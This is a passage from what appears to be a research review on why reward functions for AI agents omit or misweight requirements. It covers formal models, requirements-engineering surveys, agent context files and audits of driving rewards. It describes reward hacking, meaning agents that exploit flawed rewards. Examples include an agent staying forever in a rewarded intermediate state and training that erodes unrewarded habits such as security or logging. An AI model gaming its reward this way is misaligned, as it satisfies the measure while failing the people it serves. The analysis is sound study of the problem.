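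The example also shows an error in how Wang and Huang interpret their index. They state that a covered quality gets too much effort exactly when D is above 1, and too little when D is below 1. Here D is exactly 1 for both covered qualities, yet each gets 47% too much because the effort withdrawn from the uncovered quality goes to them. If the reward weights were 0.8, D would fall to 0.84, and each would still get 46% too much. Whether a quality gets too much or too little effort depends on how its D compares with that of the others, not on whether it exceeds 1.

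### Do more tools mean less coverage?

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse without limit as agents gain tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, namely whether the agent uses it properly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the output of one is suitable input for the other. With T tools, the number of qualities is therefore at least

N = T + αT(T − 1)/2,

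where α is the share of pairs that interact. If every check covers one quality and the money for checks grows only in line with the number of tools, coverage falls toward zero. Suppose that all pairs interact and designers can afford five checks per tool. With 10 tools they can cover 50 of 55 qualities, or 91%. With 100 tools they can cover 500 of 5,050, or 10%.

This depends on α staying constant as the number of tools, T, grows. Wang and Huang defend the assumption by pointing out that if α were zero, the tools would be fully independent and there would be little point in combining them. But α can shrink without the interactions disappearing. If each tool exchanges data with only four others, there are two interacting pairs per tool regardless of T. That makes 3T qualities in total, so five checks per tool are more than enough. Engineers design modular software partly to limit interactions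 like this.

A check may also cover more than one quality. In the upload example, downloading a file and comparing it with the original would reveal a fault in the upload code, the storage or the download code. Wang and Huang anticipate this objection and reply that a single overall score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however much the evaluator takes into account. Their own model contradicts this, because its agent responds to a single sum of rewarded qualities and would divide its effort perfectly if that sum contained all N with the right weights. A single score does make it harder to find out which quality caused a failure, but it can still reward that quality.

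Even if coverage does fall toward zero, the loss of value need not grow. Wang and Huang treat this growth as a consequence of their first result, which shows only that some loss exists. In the three-quality example, the loss is 11% when the reward covers two qualities and 22% when it covers one. When it covers none, the loss is zero, because the effective weights are all 0.2 and the agent divides its effort exactly as the person would. When only one of 1,000 qualities is rewarded, with weight 1, the loss is under 1%.

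The result is very different if the reward for the remaining quality grows as the others drop out. If that quality carries a weight of 1,000, the loss is 96%. Training methods that divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, are probably closer to this case, because they rescale whatever differences in reward remain. So the claim may hold for some kinds of training, but it needs an assumption about reward weights that Wang and Huang don't state. It would help to run the experiment they propose, giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation ignores.

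### Harm without an omission, and the case for stopping early

A complete list of requirements wouldn't remove the danger, because the weights can still be wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study agents that care about every attribute people care about but trade them off differently. They show that if the range of possible states is bounded, then for any state in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse, some objective that rises in every attribute leads a strong optimizer to that state. In one of their examples, a restaurant's agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but some objectives of this type lead it to sacrifice satisfaction completely for more meals.

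Cross and colleagues also examine objectives that match human judgement in almost every case. A railway agent sets two switches, and one of the four possible configurations makes two trains collide. An objective can match human judgement on the other three and still rank the collision highest. With ten switches there are 1,024 configurations, so an objective with the same flaw would be wrong on less than 0.1% of them. They say they have shown only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

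Misweighting can do severe harm even in simple settings. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that must pass through an unpleasant state to reach a valuable goal, and then needs a long time before it can try again. Suppose the unpleasant state is worth −1, the goal is worth 20 and the way back takes 100 steps on average. Pursuing the goal repeatedly then yields about 0.19 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of +1 because it leads to the goal, the agent earns more reward by staying there forever and collecting 1 per step. The true value of staying there is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

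In Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the question is how much a designer would have to specify to make a fixed objective safe. The objective scores outcomes only, and a highly capable agent then finds the best way to maximize it. They prove a lower bound on the information about human preferences that the objective must contain:

information ≥ (1 / a) × d.

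Here a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The factor d grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The division by a is there because most acceptable outcomes a designer might describe will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer needs alternatives. For a coding agent in a company, the paper suggests that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

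These figures depend heavily on how rare acceptable outcomes are. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and optimizing an arbitrary objective yields a value of about 0.01, d is only 2.3 bits. With a equal to one in a million, the bound is about 290 kilobytes, which is less than many companies' coding guidelines and test suites. The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extension lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. People's preferences are surely more regular than that, so the theorem supports the terabyte estimate only if one assumes that acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare and unrelated to one another.

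Their other main result is that, under a mild condition, even an objective with very little information can improve on a harmless starting policy if a penalty keeps the agent close to that policy. Past some point, further optimization makes things worse. The same imperfect reward can therefore be useful in a short training run and harmful in a long one. Developers already limit optimization by penalizing distance from an earlier model and by stopping training early.

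### When an omission does no harm

The assumptions of these models also show when an omitted requirement is safe.

**The requirement may be met as a side effect of something the reward covers.** The minimum theorem requires every attribute to use resources. Suppose the web application already has a shared upload function that cleans file names. Calling it is the quickest way to pass the six tests, so the agent handles malicious names correctly without being rewarded for it. Wang and Huang accept that qualities the reward doesn't cover can benefit in this way, but expect some neglect to remain wherever those qualities only partly overlap with the ones it does cover.

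An agent may have learned to write log messages from human code, long before its reinforcement learning began. If all its attempts at a task include them, the habit persists because the reward has no attempts without logging to favour. But the reward doesn't favour logging either, so once some attempts skip it and pass more often because they finish in time, training reinforces skipping it.

**Violating the requirement gains nothing.** Leaving unrelated code alone usually takes less work than changing it, so an agent has no incentive to interfere. But on a task where the fastest way to pass a test is to alter a function that other parts of the application use, the agent gains by violating the requirement.

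In all three cases, training on the reward doesn't necessarily make the agent worse at the requirement, but it may not make the agent better at it either. Even if neglecting a full disk brings no advantage, an agent that never learned to deal with one won't start doing so.

Developers can measure whether success on rewarded requirements carries over to others. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes training a system on some requirements and testing it on others it has never encountered. Each requirement has its own measure of failure, set of situations and threshold. Once the system meets a threshold, doing better earns nothing, so it can't make up for failing one requirement by excelling at another. This matters especially for rare events. In the paper's driving example, a model can improve its average score by predicting ordinary driving on wide roads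 more precisely while becoming worse at avoiding rare hazards. A separate requirement for hazards prevents this, however seldom they occur.

They also calculate how many new requirements such a test needs. With their simplest method, estimating the gap between trained and untrained requirements to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, takes

8 ln(4/δ) / ε²

requirements. They measure each violation as the square of the amount by which the failure exceeds its threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 3,506 requirements. The more serious difficulty is where these come from. The guarantee applies only to the population of requirements from which the designers draw. If they never think of security, the training set and the test set will both lack it, and a perfect result will reveal nothing about it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say openly that choosing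 requirements that reflect people's intentions remains unsolved.

### Which requirements go missing

All these models take the set of omitted requirements as given. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the designer mention a limited number of attributes and prove their theorem for any choice. In their example, they remark that ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, but their proof doesn't use this difference. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat the difficulty of measuring each task as an input to their model. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy assume in their main theorem that the values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, which rules out any systematic pattern.

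Wang and Huang come closest to predicting which qualities will suffer, but their index can't distinguish between the qualities a reward leaves out. D is 1 − λ for all of them, so security, documentation and the handling of full disks rank equally last. Giving each quality its own λ could separate them, because some habits may survive training better than others. The index would still need a list of what the reward leaves out, and that list depends on what designers think of, what they bother to write down and what they have the resources to check.

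## What people leave out when they state requirements

Designers can deliberately reward only the requirements they have noticed. Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that finds out what a system needs to do (called elicitation) and writes it down. Its researchers have studied for years which requirements get missed in the process. The specifications they study are written for human developers, but writing one is much the same task as designing a reward.

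### How common omission is

NaPiRE ("Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering") is a series of company surveys that Daniel Méndez Fernández and Stefan Wagner started in 2012. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (Palomares, Franch and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the most comprehensive empirical study in the field. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) reports on the second round, which covered ten countries in 2014 and 2015. The organisers invited one representative per company, or one per business unit in some large companies. Of the 354 organisations that agreed to take part, 228 completed the questionnaire.

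Respondents chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21. "Incomplete and / or hidden requirements" came first, with 109 votes (48%), ahead of poor communication with the customer (41%). Of those 109 respondents, 43 said the problem had caused a project to fail. It ranked among the top three in small, medium and large companies, whether they planned projects in advance or worked in short agile cycles.

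No single cause of incomplete or hidden requirements dominates. Respondents gave 91 causes, and the two most frequent, weak qualifications and lack of experience among the people who gather requirements, each made up only about 9%. In *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements*, Kalinowski, Felderer and colleagues (2016) examined the answers from 14 Austrian and 74 Brazilian organisations more closely. According to Méndez Fernández and colleagues, the leading causes in those two countries also included missing domain knowledge and unclear business needs.

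These results show that people often omit requirements, but not which ones. An "incomplete" specification may lack a feature or a security rule. The list of 21 problems included "unclear / unmeasurable non-functional requirements", which missed the top ten, so at most 42 respondents (18%) chose it. That is weak evidence against a special problem with non-functional requirements, because the option describes requirements that people stated badly rather than omitted.

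### Which qualities go undocumented

In the 2018 round of the NaPiRE survey, respondents reported which qualities were particularly important to their project and which ones its requirements documents covered. Robiolo, Scott and colleagues (2019) analysed 398 responses in *Technical Debt and Waste in Non-Functional Requirements Documentation*. Maintainability was the quality respondents most often called important without documenting it (31% of all respondents), closely followed by reliability (also 31%). Safety came second to last, with 17%.

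These percentages make a quality look well documented if few people care about it. Dividing by the number of respondents who called each quality important gives a different order:

| Quality | Respondents who called it important | Share of these who did not document it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 107 | 64% |
| Portability | 77 | 60% |
| Maintainability | 228 | 54% |
| Reliability | 239 | 51% |
| Compatibility | 169 | 41% |
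| Security | 205 | 39% |
| Performance | 233 | 39% |
| Usability | 255 | 38% |

Overall, 46% of the qualities that respondents called important were missing from their documents. Performance and usability are near the bottom of the table, and users soon notice a slow or confusing program. Safety and reliability often depend on rare failures, while poor maintainability or portability shows only when someone has to change the program or move it to another system.

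Security doesn't fit this explanation, since a vulnerability can stay hidden for years. Outside pressure may account for its position. Palomares and colleagues summarise a survey of 374 people at Chinese companies, which found that security standards were widely used, usually because of compliance rules and audits. In the NaPiRE data, 15% of respondents documented security without calling it particularly important, a higher share than for any other quality. But the Chinese survey also found that companies often failed to elicit security requirements explicitly early on and mostly considered them during implementation.

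The table has no row for functional requirements, so it can't show whether non-functional requirements fare worse as a group. In *Views on Quality Requirements in Academia and Practice*, Vogelsang, Eckhardt and colleagues (2020) asked practitioners whether they agreed with 21 statements from research papers. They analysed answers from 103 of the 109 people who completed the survey. Most agreed that elicitation focuses on functional requirements and that many quality requirements remain undiscovered.

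But most respondents rejected the claim that quality requirements often go undocumented, and in a related survey 88% said they documented them. This is compatible with the 46% in the NaPiRE data, because a company that documents performance but no other quality requirement can truthfully say it documents quality requirements.

The survey also bears on the rival explanation that people leave out whatever is hard to check. Only 8% of respondents disagreed that testing quality requirements takes a lot of time, and 55% agreed that most types are difficult to test properly. Yet 86% disagreed that testing them is impossible. Testers were less likely than other respondents to call the testing time-consuming, so some of the reluctance may come from people overestimating the effort.

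The neglect also seems avoidable. Respondents from the railway industry tended to deny both that elicitation favours functional requirements and that many quality requirements go undiscovered. The sample included few of them, so this is weak evidence, but it fits an industry where a specification may set a minimum number of hours between dangerous failures. People on small projects also tended to deny that many quality requirements go undiscovered.

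In most interview studies, functional requirements come first, though the samples are small. Robiolo and colleagues cite one with 14 developers in two organisations, both of which gave functional requirements precedence. For *Non-functional Requirements Documentation in Agile Software Development*, Behutiye and Karhapää (2017) interviewed practitioners at four companies. They write that non-functional requirements often have lower priority in agile development and usually go undocumented. The smaller companies relied on what their developers already knew, so developers who joined later found these requirements hard to understand.

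Some practices are better than this picture suggests. In the second NaPiRE round, 54% of respondents said they documented non-functional requirements with numbers, and 38% said they documented them without numbers. In *Status Quo in Requirements Engineering*, Wagner, Méndez Fernández and colleagues (2018) suspect that many were thinking of performance, which is easier to quantify than security or maintainability.

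All of these studies rely on what practitioners say about their own work. Respondents can report a requirement they knew about but didn't write down, but not one that never occurred to them. Counting the defects caused by missing requirements, and sorting them by class, would capture more of the requirements that respondents never thought of.

### What developers tell coding agents

Instructions to coding agents provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Many software projects now contain a context file, which an agent reads at the start of every session. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 of these files and sorted the contents of a random sample of 332 by hand.

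| Subject of the instructions | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Running and writing tests | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, including code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Maintenance | 44.6% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |
| User interface and user experience | 8.7% |

They conclude that developers prioritise functional matters and rarely specify non-functional requirements. The figures for security and performance support the claim about non-functional requirements, but the claim about functional matters depends on an unusual use of "functional" that includes rules about code style and architecture. Many of these rules are cross-cutting, such as those on naming conventions or where business logic belongs. So developers do state cross-cutting requirements to agents, at least those that come up in everyday work.

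About six out of seven context files contain no rules about security, even though a context file is the natural place for rules that apply to every task. Some programs handle nothing sensitive and don't need such rules, and developers may also mention security in the request for a particular task.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues inspected 100 later edits to these files and found that 66 added instructions, while deletions were much rarer. Edits typically came a day or more apart, and the researchers infer that developers add rules as they encounter new requirements. If so, developers soon write down frequent annoyances, but they may never write down a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks.

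Stating a rule can change an agent's behaviour. In one project, the share of relevant lines in AI-written changes that broke an indentation rule fell from 61% to 11% after the rule was added to the context file. In another, the rate fell from 20% to 8%. Two projects can't prove that the rule caused the change. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) detected no improvement in correctness from general context files in three Python projects, though its data can't exclude a gain of up to 10–15 percentage points. The two results are compatible, because code can follow a style guide better without passing more tests.

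### Why people leave things out

Underspecification is a common feature of human language, according to linguistics research cited in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). Speakers leave out what they expect listeners to supply. Requirements researchers, including Vincenzo Gervasi and colleagues, use the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but don't articulate. For example, an office manager may know that two clients often send files called "scan.pdf" but never think to mention it to a developer.

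In the 1980s, the quality researcher Noriaki Kano distinguished several ways in which product features affect customers. One category is "must-be" qualities, which customers take for granted. Customers aren't pleased to find these qualities but are angry when they are missing, so they rarely mention them when asked what they want. For example, few clients would think to request that an upload feature not lose their files.

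Both explanations apply to functional requirements as much as to any others. People may also fail to write down that a file should come back unchanged. But a developer who tries the feature once will notice a corrupted file, whereas weak protection against malicious file names causes no trouble in an ordinary trial. So even if people forget obvious requirements of every class equally often, the resulting specification or set of tests may mainly lack non-functional ones.

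Cross-cutting concerns may also be no one's clear responsibility. There is a sign of this in the survey by Vogelsang and colleagues, where architects tended to agree that architects are the main people who elicit quality requirements, while requirements engineers tended to disagree. Each group could leave a requirement to the other, although the survey doesn't show that this happens. Palomares and colleagues also describe a study of 11 Swedish software companies, few of which were largely effective at identifying and documenting how requirements depend on one another.

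A designer may also leave out a requirement because of a false belief about the agent. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, express this mathematically. They represent what the designer wants as a set of expectations about how often the agent visits certain states. For example,

⟨S, =, 0⟩

means that the agent should never enter any state in the set S. The designer also has a mental model of the task, including what the agent can do and what its actions lead to. A reward is "human-sufficient" if every policy that the designer thinks could result from it meets all the expectations in that mental model. It is misspecified if some policy that is optimal in the real task violates an expectation.

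A designer who believes that any competent agent will wait until a file is safely stored expects the upload feature never to lose a client's file. To this designer, a penalty for lost files would change nothing, so the reward seems complete without one. Thinking the design through again doesn't help, because the designer would rely on the same false belief. Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a robot that jumps onto a table, which a user might not forbid because they wrongly think it's impossible.

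They also prove that, for some tasks, no reward is both human-sufficient and correctly specified. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the designer has confused the two switches. Any reward that makes the designer expect success then leads the agent to press the wrong switch. The example works only if the reward depends on which switch the agent presses. If the designer could reward arrival in the safe state, the agent would find the right switch anyway. Rewarding outcomes can therefore protect against a designer's mistaken beliefs about how to achieve them, but it doesn't help when the designer fails to think of an outcome.

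If designers leave out requirements mainly because they have false beliefs about the agent, omissions should depend on how far the agent's behaviour differs from what designers expect, and not directly on the class of requirement. Omissions should also become rarer as designers gain experience with a particular agent. The steady additions to context files fit this prediction, but they also fit the other explanations.

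### What models supply without being told

Leaving a requirement unstated does little harm if the agent meets it anyway. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models meet unstated requirements when explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each of these three tasks, they collected 20 plausible requirements from published prompts, a model's suggestions about what might go wrong, and an analysis of actual errors. Each main prompt stated ten of the requirements, and the researchers checked the outputs against all 20.

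Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. In 41.1% of cases, a model still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about bad weather. The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the overall figures are probably out of date. The difference between kinds of requirement may last longer, because Yang and colleagues attribute it to how universal a requirement is. Developers can train a model to meet widely shared expectations about format, but corner cases are hard to predict.

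Developers seem to include instructions that models don't need, rather than leaving out exactly what models do by default. When the researchers left out requirements that came from existing prompts, models still guessed 65.2% of them. The study's comparison with other requirements exaggerates this pattern, however, because those requirements came from likely failures and observed errors, which made them harder to guess from the start.

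Models' unprompted behaviour also changes between versions. When the researchers compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. An update to GPT-4o between May and August 2024 made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A developer who had never written this requirement down would probably have had no test for it.

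Stating every requirement has a downside too, because models meet them less reliably as the list grows. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. So it can make sense to leave out of a prompt what the model already does reliably. This doesn't apply to tests that run after the agent has finished, since the model doesn't have to track them all while it works, although someone still has to build and run them.

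### From specifications to rewards

A gap in a specification can become a gap in the reward. In the second NaPiRE round, 53% of respondents said they defined acceptance criteria for requirements, and 50% said they checked whether their tests covered the requirements. Wagner and colleagues count both as common practice. Tests based on a specification tend to miss whatever it leaves out, and if a developer uses those tests as a verifier, the reward has the same gap.

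An omission that does no harm in a specification may matter in a reward, because a developer can fill the gap and a verifier can't. For example, a professional developer asked for an upload feature may clean the file names without being told to, and ask the client what should happen when two files share a name. The smaller companies in the study by Behutiye and Karhapää depended on developers to fill gaps in this way.

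One objection is that the agent is also a kind of reader, since a language model has learned many professional norms from the human code and text in its earlier training. Yang and colleagues found that models often met requirements nobody had stated, which partly supports this objection.

But leaving a requirement out of a reward, unlike leaving it out of a prompt, allows training to wear away the model's habit of meeting it, as can happen with writing log messages. The changes between model versions show that unrequested habits shift as developers train new models. The study doesn't identify which part of the training caused those shifts, and its requirements concerned matters such as readable layout, not the security of code. People who write reward functions or benchmark tasks may also differ from the practitioners in these surveys, so only audits of their work can show what they leave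 out.

The case for transfer is most convincing for requirements that matter only in unusual situations. People easily overlook these requirements because the situations rarely arise while they are trying out the system, and models were also least likely to meet them unprompted. For example, a designer may not think to test the system with a full disk, which the model may also fail to handle.

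## Audits of reward functions written by hand

Anyone can read a published reward function and see what it scores, so it is more direct evidence than a survey of practitioners, which depends on what people remember and admit. Autonomous driving suits such an audit because people broadly agree on what makes a good drive. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight attributes of a drive: progress towards the destination, time taken, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel use, wear on the car, passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car.

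Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and closely studied ten of them, dating from 2017 to 2020. They wrote to the researchers for details that the papers left out. The journal version (2023) applies eight "sanity checks" to the reward functions. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

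| Check | What counts as failing | Failures among the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 use shaping; none of the 8 studied closely discusses a guarantee |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two trips the opposite way from nearly everyone | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | A dangerous driver scores higher than a parked car | 9 of 9 |
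| Loopholes | Trained agents behave badly in a way the reward encourages | No blatant cases |
| Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that people want | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | The reward counts one outcome twice | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Designers tuned the reward by watching agents learn | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem, such as when an episode ends | 9 of 10 |

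Shaping means adding rewards for behaviour that usually accompanies success, so that the agent learns faster. Examples from the driving papers include keeping to the centre of the lane and not changing lanes. These stand-ins for good driving can fail, because a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

### How much risk a reward tolerates

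For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compare a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car. Of the nine rewards for which they could estimate both scores, seven give the crash the higher one. (In the tenth paper's task, collisions appear to be impossible.)

The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives almost no weight to damage. The agent earns 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed it gains. It loses up to 2 points for driving on the pavement and up to 2 for driving in the wrong lane. According to Knox and colleagues, damage is measured from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.00002. On a one-kilometre route, they estimate 1,003 points for a successful trip, 501 for one that ends in a crash and 0 for staying parked. The crash lowers the total by about 500 points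 almost entirely because it ends the trip early.

One of the seven rewards comes from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues warn against judging it by real-world safety standards. Excluding that reward leaves six out of eight.

The other two rewards rank the crash below the parked car, so the question is how far below. Knox and colleagues answer it with an indifference point, the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

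G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Here G is the total reward for a trip. Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

One of these two rewards, from a 2018 paper on crossing road junctions, gives +1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, which is 20 steps, and that a parked car waits for the full time limit of 20 seconds, which is 100 steps. The totals are then

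- success: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8;
- crash halfway: −10 − 0.1 = −10.1;
- parked: −1.

The value of p is 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835, so a car that crashes on about one crossing in six scores as well as one that never moves.

To compare rewards for different tasks, they convert p into distance:

km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful trip.

The 0.5 accounts for the half of the trip completed before the crash. With a crossing of about 20 metres, the result is 0.11 km per collision. For the most cautious of the nine rewards, the figure is about 1 km per collision.

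Knox and colleagues use drunk teenage drivers as a human benchmark, taking the rate of police-reported collisions among American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplying it by 37 to account for drunkenness. Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a car that crashes just under 2,000 times as often as this benchmark scores higher than a parked one. The benchmark is rough, and police reports miss minor bumps, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The junction reward would need a collision penalty of roughly 180,000 instead of 10 to meet the benchmark.

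An agent rarely has to choose between parking and crashing, and all of these rewards still score a successful trip highest. But the same weights also affect smaller decisions. In the junction task, pulling out one second earlier saves five steps, worth 0.05 points, while a crash loses about 10.9. The agent gains by pulling out early whenever this raises the risk of a crash by less than about 1 in 220. A car that took that much risk at ten junctions a day would crash about once every three weeks.

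### The case for small penalties

There is a practical argument for keeping collision penalties low. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so under a severe penalty it may correctly learn that it does best by not moving, and then never learn to drive.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or keep the true reward separate from temporary help with learning. For example, the penalty for a crash could start low and rise to its proper value as the agent improves. They also point out that the penalty that best supports learning depends on how well the agent currently drives, whereas the penalty a crash deserves doesn't.

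This is a good reply in principle, but the audit doesn't show that it works. Knox and colleagues leave it to future work to demonstrate that agents can learn from rewards that pass the first three checks. But the argument helps explain the low penalties. Designers tune the weights while crashes are frequent, then keep the same weights for an agent that should almost never crash.

Another difficulty is that seconds, traffic fines and injuries are measured in different units, and there is no obvious way to add them. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, since governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million.

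### Which driving requirements are missing

Knox and colleagues judged that all ten of the closely studied rewards lack at least one of the eight attributes. They call this exercise highly subjective because an acceleration penalty, for example, partly covers both fuel use and passenger experience. Time, collisions and progress appear most often. None of the ten formulas has an explicit term for fuel or vehicle wear.

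*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) covers more papers and sorts the terms of driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. It cites the papers that have each kind of term but doesn't give totals. The totals below count those citations for the 28 hand-written rewards whose method of combining terms the review describes.

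| Requirement | Rewards cited as including it | Remaining rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 26 | 2 |
| Progress | 22 | 6 |
| Comfort | 12 | 16 |
| Traffic rules | 9 | 19 |
| Fuel and other costs | 0 | 28 |
| Adapting the reward to the driving context | 0 | 28 |

The last column overstates the gaps, because a missing citation doesn't prove that a term is missing. The CARLA reward, for instance, penalises driving in the wrong lane, but the review doesn't cite it under traffic rules. The evidence on comfort is firmer, since Abouelazm and colleagues say outright that nine of the 16 leave it out. They add that the rewards consistently omit economic aspects such as fuel efficiency, and that none of the papers adapts its reward to the driving context. Seven of the 28 rewards are also among the 19 that Knox and colleagues reviewed, so the two audits aren't fully independent.

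Difficulty of measurement explains only part of this. Passenger comfort is hard to define completely. Knox and colleagues mention the fear passengers feel when a driver brakes safely but later than they would like. The industry standard for comfort measures vibrations in passengers' spines, which is little use for scoring a simulated drive. But a simulator already tracks the car's acceleration, and several of the 12 rewards with a comfort term penalise high acceleration. The designers of the other rewards could have added the same term with little extra work.

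Driving rewards changed in some ways after the period Knox and colleagues studied. The review cites three rewards, all from 2020 or later, that are based on time to collision, meaning how soon the car would hit something if nobody changed course. Such rewards penalise near misses, which are much more common than crashes. Comfort terms did not become more common. The review cites one for 9 of the 18 rewards published up to 2020 and for 3 of the 10 published from 2021 to 2023. Abouelazm and colleagues did not recalculate the indifference points, so it is unclear whether crash penalties became more realistic.

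### Underweighted crashes, missing comfort

Nearly all driving rewards include crashes, the best-known rare event in driving, but give them far too little weight. Omission is the more common problem for qualities such as comfort and economy. Many rewards leave out comfort, and almost none include fuel.

These audits complicate the prediction that rewards cover rare-event guarantees less often than functional requirements. A collision lowers the score in nearly all of these rewards, so collisions would count as covered, and the count would not reveal the most dangerous fault the audits found. An audit that counts covered requirements must therefore also check their weights, for example with the indifference point.

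Misweighted and missing requirements also need different remedies. A designer can correct a misweighted requirement by changing its weight, but if nothing in the formula depends on fuel use, changing the existing weights will not make the reward sensitive to it.

Crashes may also be unusual among rare events, because every designer of a driving reward thinks of them and untrained agents cause them all the time. The circumstances that lead to a crash are easier to overlook. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that designers make sure the reward works in the training scenarios they have in mind, so it may fail in others, such as on a new type of terrain. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for revealing test cases for driving rewards. Some of the most useful cases looked easy, including a road with only two other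 cars, where the reward under test led the automated car to crash.

### What trial and error repairs

Trial-and-error tuning is also common outside driving. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

They then watched 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design a reward for a very simple task. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. The participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The obvious choice, 1 point for every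 step without hunger and 0 otherwise, was good enough for any of the available algorithms to learn from.

Even so, 97% of the participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, as partial progress. Under that reward, the agent earned the most by standing at the water and drinking forever.

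The most common cause was that participants judged each situation separately. Most of them (83%) said, for example, that a better state should get a higher number. Only 30% mentioned that an agent accumulates rewards over time, so a small reward it can collect repeatedly may be worth more than a large one it has to travel for.

These rewards left nothing out, since the four numbers covered every combination and Booth and colleagues had told the participants the goal. Trial and error can therefore lead people to weight requirements very badly even when the requirements are complete and explicit. The study can't show which requirements people would omit from a longer list, and it used only one artificial task.

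The results also depended on the layout. Of the submitted rewards, 83% were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% were valid when they were in opposite corners. Each training run used one randomly drawn layout. If all layouts were equally likely, a participant who tried a reward once had a two-in-three chance of not testing it with food and water in opposite corners.

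Designers who tune a reward by trial and error correct the faults they notice. Knox and colleagues suggest that they found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers because designers would have noticed a car driving in circles and changed the reward. But a car that uses too much fuel looks normal on a screen, and so does one that crashes every thousand kilometres if the designer watches it for only fifty. If this explanation is right, tuning helps to create a pattern in what rewards leave out, because it removes conspicuous faults and leaves the less visible ones.

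*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) offers designers a more systematic check. A person ranks several outcomes, including gambles, and the check measures how well the reward's ranking agrees. In the paper's driving example, success is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes has an expected value of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked disagrees with the reward about one of the six pairs of outcomes, so the agreement is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1.

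In a study, 11 practitioners picked rewards that led to good policies 41% more often when they had access to this measure. But the measure treats all disagreements alike, however serious. It can reveal a missing requirement only if the outcomes the person ranks differ in how well they meet it. For example, if every drive being ranked is equally smooth, a reward that ignores comfort can still get a perfect score.

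### Buildings and robots

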